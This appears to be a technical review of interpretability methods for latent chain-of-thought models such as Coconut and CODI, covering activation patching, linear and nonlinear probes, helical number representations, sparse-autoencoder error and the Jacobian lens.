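| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent steps are placeholders that don't encode real reasoning, which is more than their experiments support. They trained the models for these tests on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent steps are almost entirely unnecessary, so training put little pressure on the models to use them. Many MMLU questions can also be answered from memory.

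The steering comparison is also uneven because five latent steps provide only five positions to alter, while up to five written steps usually contain many more tokens. And a model could perform arithmetic in its latent steps without using them to decide whether to comply with a harmful request.

The swap changed 17.9% of Coconut's answers, compared with 52.8% for written reasoning. The latent steps therefore had some influence, but roughly as many answers became correct as became incorrect. The effect ratio is useless here because there is no drop in accuracy to recover. A readout tool that found nothing in these states might not have missed anything relevant to accuracy.

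### Transferring written reasoning into a direct answer

Related experiments test how much a single state from written reasoning can contribute. They use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are ordinary language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about Coconut and CODI.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a model on each GSM8K problem twice, once with written reasoning and once with a prompt telling it to give only the answer. They copied the state at one token of the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

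For over 99% of problems, at least one such patch led to the correct answer, including many problems that the model had got wrong in writing. This is weaker evidence that the states contain the solution than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token at about half the layers, which could mean thousands of attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if a single attempt succeeded.

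The model could also generate up to 400 tokens after the patch. For Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led to a full written solution and 10.8% of the time when they led to a bare answer. States from verbs worked more often than states from calculated results (41.8% and 19.2%), and early states worked more often than late ones. Many of the patches may therefore have worked by getting the model to reason in writing again rather than by supplying a finished result.

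A later study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the written-reasoning states recovered the correct answer for Llama and 28% did for Qwen. These figures need a baseline, because the models already answer many of the questions correctly without a patch:

| Task | Llama, no patch | Llama, successful patches | Qwen, no patch | Qwen, successful patches |
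|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Boolean expressions | 58% | 47% | 72% | 56% |
| StrategyQA | 64% | 19% | 69% | 51% |
| Average of 25 tasks | 46% | 17% | 52% | 28% |

The average patch makes a correct answer less likely. The success rate suggests that the states contribute something only if the models can rarely solve the task directly, as with the first two tasks. The 17% and 28% are shares of states, not of the information in each state, so the other 83% and 72% could still contain something useful.

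The same study also provides some evidence against the idea that patches merely restart the reasoning. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had recovered the answer and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. Rotating the last state of the direct-answer prompt towards the resulting direction raised mean accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, with about 19 generated tokens per question. Using a direction averaged over a whole task gave 46% and 50%, about the same as no intervention. A general signal to start reasoning would be common to all the questions, so averaging should have preserved it.

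However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose which states went into each average. On a yes-or-no question, this could simply select states that push the model towards "yes" when "yes" is correct. The 85% result shows that a direction leading to the correct answer usually exists, but finding it required knowing that answer.

### When a used state looks unused

Patching can miss a state's role if the model can recompute the state's value from the question. The December 2025 project found direct signs of this with the logit lens, which showed that the model had partly calculated intermediate results, and even final answers, while processing the question. That may be why changing the fifth vector often left the answer unchanged, and why the researchers had to blur the question's numbers to test the latent vectors on their own.

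Information can also bypass a latent step. *Dynamics* zeroed one step and measured how much this shifted the model's predictions at each later step. In models that write out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. Latent models had more connections that skipped steps, and in Coconut these often ran from an early step straight to the last. Removing step 4, for example, would not stop a value that passes directly from step 2 to step 6.

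Liang and Pan's late swaps have the same ambiguity. The intermediate value at step 5 may be an unused leftover, or it may be a backup that matters only if the earlier copies are missing. Swapping at several steps at once would help tell these apart.

Blurring the numbers in the question removes one backup, but the model never saw an averaged question in training and may handle the latent vectors badly for that reason alone. The original vectors' 20% could therefore understate how useful they are in a normal run.

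### When an unused state looks used

The opposite error can occur if a replacement vector is unlike anything the model normally produces. The vector may then disrupt later calculations and change the answer, even if the original state contained nothing the model needed.

The *Dynamics* study used zeros for its main results and acknowledges this risk. As a check, it compared six replacements, including average states and added noise. The same steps remained the most sensitive, but the number of changed answers depended on the replacement. The ranking of steps is therefore more reliable than a figure such as 20%.

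When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states in their successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still led to the right answer. In those cases, disturbing the direct-answer prompt was apparently enough. Without this control, researchers would attribute all of the successes to the states.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a placebo for the same reason. Its main test replaces the states at the written reasoning with states from a run without written reasoning, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. The placebo replaces the same number of states at random positions elsewhere. It is essential because the measure counts any increase in the answer's probability as zero, so random disturbances would produce a positive average even if their effects cancelled out.

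Steering can exaggerate a state's role in a different way. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, nudging a single early state towards the correct answer changed more than twice as many answers as removing every latent state. This shows that the later layers respond to a push in a well-chosen direction, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on that state.

The same paper claims that transplanting latent states transfers a plan from one problem to another. Its evidence is that the model moved in the donor problem's direction 48.3% of the time. If this score counts how often the donor's answer becomes more likely, a transplant with no systematic effect would score about 50%. Few final answers changed, which also suggests that the transplant transferred little.

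Comparing same-value and different-value averages reduces these problems because both replacements are similarly unusual and differ mainly in the value they carry. None of these studies tried the method on states that the logit lens can't read, but it would work there because the researcher needs to know the intermediate value, not decode it. If same-value averages preserved the answer there and different-value averages disrupted it, the states would have to carry the value, or something closely tied to it, in a form the lens missed.

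## Is the reasoning stored in forms a linear reader cannot see?

A value can affect the answer and still escape the logit lens or a linear probe, because both tools assume that each quantity corresponds to a direction in the space of latent states. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In its strictest version, a state is a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction:

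h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Changing f₁, the first intermediate value in the team problem, from 8 to 9 moves the state a fixed distance along v₁, and a probe can recover f₁ from a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. The logit lens is more restrictive because it finds 8 only if the state points in the direction of the output matrix's row for "8".

A model might not store a value along a single direction in a single state. The value may need more than one direction. It may depend on how coordinates combine, as in the XOR example, where a weighted sum recovers nothing. Or the model may divide it among several states, so that no single state contains it. The evidence is clearest for values that need more than one direction, and linear probes can still read those.

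### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months around another. If Monday is day 0, an ideal version of the circle puts day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
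|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A reader with only the first coordinate can identify Monday but can't tell Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. If all seven days are equally likely, it recovers 1.95 of the 2.81 bits (69%), while a reader with both coordinates recovers all 2.81.

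A different single direction, at about 13° to the first, gives each day a different value, but the closest pairs are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbouring days on the circle. A little noise would be enough to make those pairs hard to tell apart.

The result also depends on what the probe predicts. A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance even with both coordinates, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle. A linear classifier with a separate score for each day gets every day right. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this broader sense, since each one lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace. Circles are therefore a problem for a search that allows only one direction per quantity, but not for linear probes in general.

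To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues had them complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved a state from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole state from a run with the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

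The circle may show how a model stores its input without showing how the model calculates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around the circle of months. It does the addition with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. A probe with one output per month could read August and February perfectly but would still miss the 14 in between.

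The circle of days may also encode less than its shape suggests. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the state towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between two days represent anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects.

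They then moved the state halfway towards the next day, on prompts that ask for an hour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model stores the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane. A probe confined to the plane would miss it, and a researcher who read positions between the days as times of day would be relying on something the model doesn't use.

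### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are closer to the problems that latent reasoning models solve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the state at a number a as

h = C · B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) contains nine functions of the number: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this one combines a line with four circles.

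The line and the circles carry different information. A number's position on the T = 10 circle depends only on its last digit, so 8 and 18 share a position there, but they have different positions on the line and the T = 100 circle. 8 and 9 are close together on the line but on opposite sides of the T = 2 circle. A probe that found only the line could show that a value was roughly 8 without distinguishing it from 9.

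Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these circles, like the hand of a clock. On the T = 10 circle, 3 is at 108° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 288°, which is the position of 8. In coordinates, adding two angles requires multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This helps with the problem raised by control tasks, that a linear probe that returned 8 might have added 3 and 5 itself. A probe could do that when predicting the sum's position on the line, but not on the T = 10 circle. If a state only stores the two digits separately, even the best linear prediction of the sum's position on the circle explains none of the variance in that position over all pairs of digits. A linear probe that finds 8 at 288° is therefore good evidence that the model did the addition.

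To measure how much of the useful information the helix captures, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with the fitted helix for the original one. They recorded how far the score of the original answer rose, and compared this with the effect of restoring the real state. The following shares come from dividing the two, using the best layer for each:

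| Task | Helix | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 39% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix does better than principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and more than twice as well as a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

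For multiplication by 1.5, the helix formula does not account for a third of the effect. Much of that third is in the principal components, which are linear, so a linear reader could recover it. A formula that is right for one operation may not cover another, and the team problem requires both addition and multiplication.

The helix is still linear in the broader sense, because nine weighted sums of the state's coordinates recover all nine functions. These experiments used ordinary language models and numbers that appear in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about intermediate values in Coconut or CODI. Fitting the same nine functions to CODI's latent steps would be an easy way to check whether those steps encode values in this form that the logit lens misses.

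### Values spread over several states

A model could also store 16 as a 10 in one latent step and a 6 in another. A probe on either step alone would recover at most part of the value, but a linear probe on the two vectors joined could recover all of it. Splitting can also hide a value completely from probes on single states. If one state holds a random digit r and another holds the last digit of 8 + r, neither state alone gives any information about the 8, but the two together determine it.

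Most of the readings so far look for each value in one state at a time, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search does, so they would miss a value split across several states. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, provide some evidence that this matters. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and ran each problem alongside a partner problem with a different answer. They then copied latent states from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the first run's output. On arithmetic problems, copying a single latent step had a small effect. Copying all six together had the largest effect of any intervention they tried, even though the question still came from the partner problem.

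That result doesn't prove that any one value is split across steps. The model may keep 8 in one step and 16 in another and need both. Or it may keep several copies of the same value, so the five unchanged steps outweigh the one the researchers replaced. Testing pairs of steps would help distinguish copies from parts of a value. If the steps hold copies, restoring a second one should matter most when it agrees with the first. If they hold parts of one value, a probe on the joined states should recover more than the best probe on either state alone.

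Intermediate values can also reach later steps through the key-value cache. At every layer and position, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use through attention. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, each latent step adds 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to this cache, while the final-layer state that researchers usually decode has 768. The cached vectors are simple functions of the states at each layer, so probing every layer can cover them, but probing only the last layer misses most of what later steps can use.

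Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in which information can pass between thought positions only through attention. It follows Coconut's training schedule but uses learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut passes from step to step. It scored 26.4% on arithmetic, compared with 35.7% for Coconut. The logit lens nevertheless recovered intermediate values from the gold trace more often in this model than in CODI. Attention alone can evidently deliver readable values to the thought positions, so finding a value in a latent step doesn't show that the step's input vector carried it there.

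### Latent steps as a trajectory

Another approach is to study how the latent state moves from one step to the next. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat the six latent steps of Coconut and CODI as points z₁ to z₆ on a path. With Δₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ for the move after step t, their main measures are

- step size: ‖Δₜ‖
- direction consistency: the cosine of the angle between Δₜ and Δₜ₋₁
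- arc length: the sum of all the step sizes
- local stability: λ(t) = log(‖Δₜ‖ / ‖Δₜ₋₁‖)

Suppose a path in two dimensions goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 1). The steps have lengths 3 and 1, so the arc length is 4. The path turns a right angle, so the direction consistency is 0. The value of λ is log(1/3) ≈ −1.1, which indicates that the path is settling down.

A reader that takes one state at a time can't show how the state changes between steps. It could decode an 8 at two successive steps even if the rest of the vector had changed completely. Researchers might look for information the reader missed at steps where the vector changes a lot but no decoded value does.

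The four measures don't show what a state contains. If we rotated every state in the same way, all four would stay the same, even though the logit lens would return entirely different tokens. So the measures can't recover any of the unread share of the reasoning by themselves.

Duraipandian and colleagues computed the measures for GPT-2 versions of both models on 8,792 GSM8k problems. In CODI, λ was negative throughout. In Coconut it rose sharply at step 3, which they interpret as the model branching into several candidate lines of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that λ is automatically positive when a normal move follows a small one, and they report an unusually small move from the second step to the third. They acknowledge that linking these patterns to reasoning would require causal tests.

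The link to correct answers is also weak. The paper's discussion associates correct answers in CODI with shorter paths, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) compared correct and incorrect Coconut paths on similar measures and found no substantial difference.

Aswal and colleagues tested how well the next latent state can be predicted from earlier ones, using a linear map, a small neural network, or simply a copy of the previous state. On logic puzzles, copying did about as well as the other two methods for standard Coconut and CODI. The states hardly changed, which fits the finding that removing them barely affects accuracy on those puzzles.

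On arithmetic, copying failed and the neural network predicted best, with the linear map close behind. When the researchers repeated the test on only the directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive, the neural network had a clear advantage. Removing those directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This suggests that the nonlinear part of the change is concentrated in the directions that matter for the answer. However, the evidence is mixed, because amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the sensitive ones.

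This comes closest here to comparing linear and nonlinear readers on latent reasoning, but it concerns how states change, not how they store values. A model could store 8 and 2 linearly, and multiplying them to get 16 would still be a nonlinear step. Training linear and nonlinear probes to predict 16 from the same states would directly test how the value is stored.

### The part that sparse autoencoders leave out

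Another way to look for hidden content is to remove everything a linear description captures and examine what remains. A sparse autoencoder approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers call the part it fails to reproduce, the error, "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on ordinary text. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original state h as well as a linear map can, which divides it into two parts:

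h − SAE(h) = Bh + n

Bh is the part of the autoencoder's error that a linear map can predict, and n is the nonlinear part. The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they also estimated how the parts change as the dictionary grows. The total share of variance unexplained follows the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317), where W is the number of directions in the dictionary. The nonlinear part stays at about 0.122. These curves imply the following:

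| Dictionary size | Total unexplained | Linearly predictable | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 1 million | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| No limit | 19% | 6% | 12% |

The last row assumes that the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested. If it does, larger dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear 12%.

Losing the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error also hurts the model's performance. Researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, ran the model on the result and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Both parts reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict.

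The state h is a linear function of itself, so n can only be nonlinear because SAE(h) is. An autoencoder that dropped weak features below some threshold would produce nonlinear error even if the model stored everything linearly, and a linear probe applied to the original state could still read all of it. The equation therefore doesn't show that 12% of a state's content is in a form that linear readers can't detect.

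Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part differs in kind from features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable. A better method of choosing which directions to use reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. These differences are real but modest, and they don't show that the nonlinear part contains any intermediate results.

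Scores for sparse autoencoders also need a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the random models' states about as well as the trained models' states, and another language model could explain the features from both about equally accurately.

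One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to one or a few. A random network passes on much of the structure of its input text, and an autoencoder can find that structure even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did not divide the error into linear and nonlinear parts. If a random copy of Gemma also had a nonlinear part of about 12%, that part would probably come from autoencoders and text, not from anything the model had learned to compute.

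### Why not use a more powerful reader?

The obvious way to look for what linear tools might miss is to train a nonlinear probe. But as Hewitt and Liang pointed out, a flexible probe can calculate an answer that the model has not calculated itself. One might hope to solve this with interventions. If changing the part of a state that a nonlinear map labels "8" also changes the model's answer in the right way, the map seems to have found something real.

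Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a network can pass a test for implementing an algorithm without implementing it. The test, called causal abstraction, uses a reversible map φ to turn the latent state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm, such as the first intermediate value. The researcher replaces those coordinates with the ones from another problem, applies φ in reverse and lets the network continue. The network passes if its output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

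They prove that if φ is unrestricted, any network can appear to implement any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for standard language models. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the exact input from the state and rearrange the states so that every replacement has the required effect. For the team problem, one such map could make the model appear to calculate 8 × 2 and add 8, while another could make the same model appear to take the shortcut 8 × 3.

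Experiments suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. With nonlinear maps, both language models with random weights and small trained models that couldn't do the task matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

The proof doesn't hold if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that models store values linearly, which is the question at issue. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper concludes that researchers should still use more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check carefully for false pathways.

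Choosing the form of the code in advance also helps. The helix is a nonlinear function of the number, but it has only nine terms and fails on shuffled numbers, so it can't match an arbitrary algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the models to the algorithm perfectly. That suggests comparing how complex a map must be for a trained model and for a random one, much as Voita and Titov compare code lengths for real and random labels.

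The five-layer transformer that Liang and Pan trained on polynomial iteration would be a good test case, because the logit lens recovered almost none of its intermediate states. A researcher could first train linear probes on several positions and layers together, then fit circles, which suit remainders after division by 50, and finally try a small neural network. The researcher would also test each reader on a copy of the model with random weights and on problems left out of the reader's training. If only the neural network recovered the states, and it did far better on the trained model than on the random copy, that would be reasonable evidence that the model had calculated the states and stored them in a form that linear readers miss.

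## Does the reasoning pass through concepts that have words?

Unlike a linear probe, a vocabulary projection doesn't need a researcher to choose which concepts to look for, because the model's tokens supply the list. Researchers can therefore read reasoning steps that nobody thought to label, but only if those steps use concepts on the list.

### Concepts without a token

A vocabulary projection scores each token separately, so a concept that takes several tokens to write shows up only as fragments. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeatedly ran into this problem when decoding states from Anthropic's Claude models. "Blackmail" appeared as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". "Prompt injection" appeared as two separate tokens, which the person reading the list had to connect.

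Long numbers have the same problem. If a tokenizer splits 1425 into "14" and "25", a state that encodes 1425 and one that encodes 1437 could both put "14" at the top of the list.

Other quantities have no name, short or long, that a model would be likely to write. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the word "doubled" describes the multiplication, but no common word means "with 7 added". A list of tokens also leaves out how its items relate. It might contain 8 and 16 without showing that the model is about to add them.

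### What survives projection to scores

These limits come from reading the tokens by name. The projection itself need not lose much information. GPT-2's output matrix produces many more scores than a state has dimensions, so a researcher can normally solve for the rescaled vector from those scores. Most of the loss happens when the researcher looks at only the top ten tokens.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information remains in shorter lists of scores (logits are the scores before softmax). They showed three vision-language models an image and asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image, using either the model's hidden states or its final scores for a fixed set of tokens. For Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated scenes of simple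 objects, the results were:

| What the probe receives | Colour of the object asked about (chance: 12%) | Size of that object (chance: 50%) | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Scores for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| Scores for about 65–80 tokens | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
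| Scores for about 500–600 tokens | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

A probe given none of this information has an average counting error of 2.00. A few hundred scores therefore keep nearly everything a linear probe can find about the object in question and much of what it can find about the background.

The third row is the most relevant to reading by name. The variants are tokens such as "Yes" and "NO". None of them refers to a size or a colour, but how the model divides its scores among them carries some information about both. A person reading the tokens would learn only the answer to the question.

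These are properties of the input rather than results the model had to work out, and the probes don't show that the model used them. The study does show that a value missing from the top-ranked words can still be recovered from the scores. But this takes a trained probe, and a linear probe on the full list of scores is little more than a linear probe on the state itself.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues correct for them by measuring how a change at an earlier layer affects the model's later output.

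Suppose we slightly change one number in the state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer states at that position and later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such shifts, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

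The Jacobian lens then applies the averaged matrix before the model's usual output step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. J_ℓ is computed from the model's derivatives, while the tuned lens's matrices are fitted to the model's final prediction.

Averaging across contexts is meant to separate the concepts a model is generally disposed to put into words from how it uses them in one context. A direction that makes "spider" more likely in most contexts still shows that effect after averaging. But if a direction raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens will therefore tend to miss a value whose effect on the wording depends heavily on context.

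In tests with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered them more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-hop factual questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact, and substantial for problems that test the order of operations. The tuned lens did worst because it tended to return the model's final output instead of the intermediate concept. On a question where the model goes from Mars to "red", the tuned lens returned "red" starting 38% of the way through the network. This tendency could also explain why the tuned lens found so many final answers in CODI's latent steps.

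The Jacobian lens also showed the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list at about layer 71 (on a scale where the last layer is 100), 42 at about layer 79, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching in other values for 21 and 42 changed the answer at around layers 71 and 79 respectively.

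### Dividing a state into two parts

Row i of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction associated with token i. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to divide a state into a part that words can describe and a remainder:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r

Here v₁ to v_k are the directions for a few chosen tokens, the amounts a₁ to a_k can't be negative, and r is the remainder. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the set of states that can be built this way with no remainder. A search procedure picks the tokens that reconstruct h best.

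The limit on k is necessary because there are more tokens than dimensions, and the tokens' directions typically span the whole space. Without a limit, a combination of tokens could rebuild almost any state, and nearly everything would look word-linked. The researchers usually allow up to 25 tokens. In the middle and later layers, this is typically the point where adding another token helps no more than adding a random direction.

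With that limit, the word-linked part never explains more than 10% of the variance in the states beyond what the same number of random directions would. Counting features found by sparse autoencoders gives a similar result. At the best layer, about 15% of the features line up closely with a few word directions, excluding features that just trigger the next token. Many of the others track details such as markdown headers or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

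Even 25 is too high a count of separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model read the word "shark", "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" were near the top of the list. When it read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present at a time across all the layers examined, and only one or two at any single layer. Nearby numbers also appear together. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens returned "forty" along with 39, 41, 43 and "thirty". A search of the top ten tokens for a gold trace could count one of these nearby numbers as an intermediate value.

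### Small in variance, large in effect

To find out how much this small part affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another. Given the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix V, they measured how much of each the state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the state contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

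On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model still had to work out the number of legs, and that the swaps worked not just because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6".

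These swaps use only word-linked directions, so they can't show whether the remainder would work as well. The researchers therefore built a separate probe for each intermediate concept. For China, for example, they averaged the model's states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. They split each probe into a word-linked part and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 two-hop prompts:

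| What they swapped | Share of the probe's variance | Answers redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for the two words | – | 60% |
| Word-linked part of the probe | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's word-linked coordinates held at their original values | About 85–90% | 6% |

With 90 prompts, sampling error is about 10 points either way, so the gap between 61% and 28% is probably real. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that when the remainder changes the answer, it is mostly because later layers convert the new concept into word-linked form.

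The 6% may make the remainder look weaker than it is. Holding the word-linked coordinates fixed stops the model from rewriting the concept, but also keeps the original concept in place at every layer. If the word-linked part still indicates China while the remainder indicates France, the test shows which has the stronger effect when they disagree. Replacing the word-linked part with an average over many concepts would test what the remainder can do on its own.

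Some of the remainder's variance may also be noise, because a probe averaged over a limited number of prompts keeps traces of those prompts. These traces would add to the variance without affecting the answer. So the 85–90% may not all be information about the concept that words don't capture.

Even so, on these questions, reading only the word-linked directions would miss most of the probe's variance but recover the part that affects the answer more.

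### Numbers and line lengths

The same method worked much less well for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 16 kinds of prompt about countries, months, animals and number words, such as prompts asking for a country's capital, language or continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded. None of the 48 swaps between number words succeeded.

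Number words were also the weakest concepts in the lens before any swap. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the word-linked part, or it stores them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number words. The second explanation is plausible because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in other models, and swapping the amounts along two directions need not move the state from one number's position on the helix to another's.

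Calculated results behaved differently. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, this time on Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7). Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, because the model doubled the new value and added 7. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7). But replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the word-linked part. Most of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models showed a similar contrast between results and the numbers that produce them.

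The researchers also drew an attribution graph for this problem, which traces how much each part of the earlier states contributes to the output. All the intermediate results appeared in it by name, but most of the influence on the output ran through the remainder. Some of that influence may be routine work, such as recognising that a number should come next, but the graph doesn't separate routine work from arithmetic. A complete list of intermediate values can therefore leave much of the calculation undescribed.

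Line length provides a clearer miss. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 11 such passages and varied the task. The results for one of them were:

| Task | Numbers visible in the lens? | Normal output | After swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
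| Continue the text | No | Line break at about the right place | No change |
| Give the length of the line | Yes, at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes, at more than 20 positions | F | S |

When the model merely continues the text, it uses the count, but no number appears in the Jacobian lens readout. Earlier research found representations of line length in language models, so other tools can read this information. The lens misses essentially all of it for this quantity and this task.

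The first and third tasks need the same count, and Claude doesn't write the number in either, but the third also requires using the count in an unusual further operation. The researchers think word-linked directions serve as a common format that many parts of the network can use, while a practised skill such as breaking lines uses a separate route.

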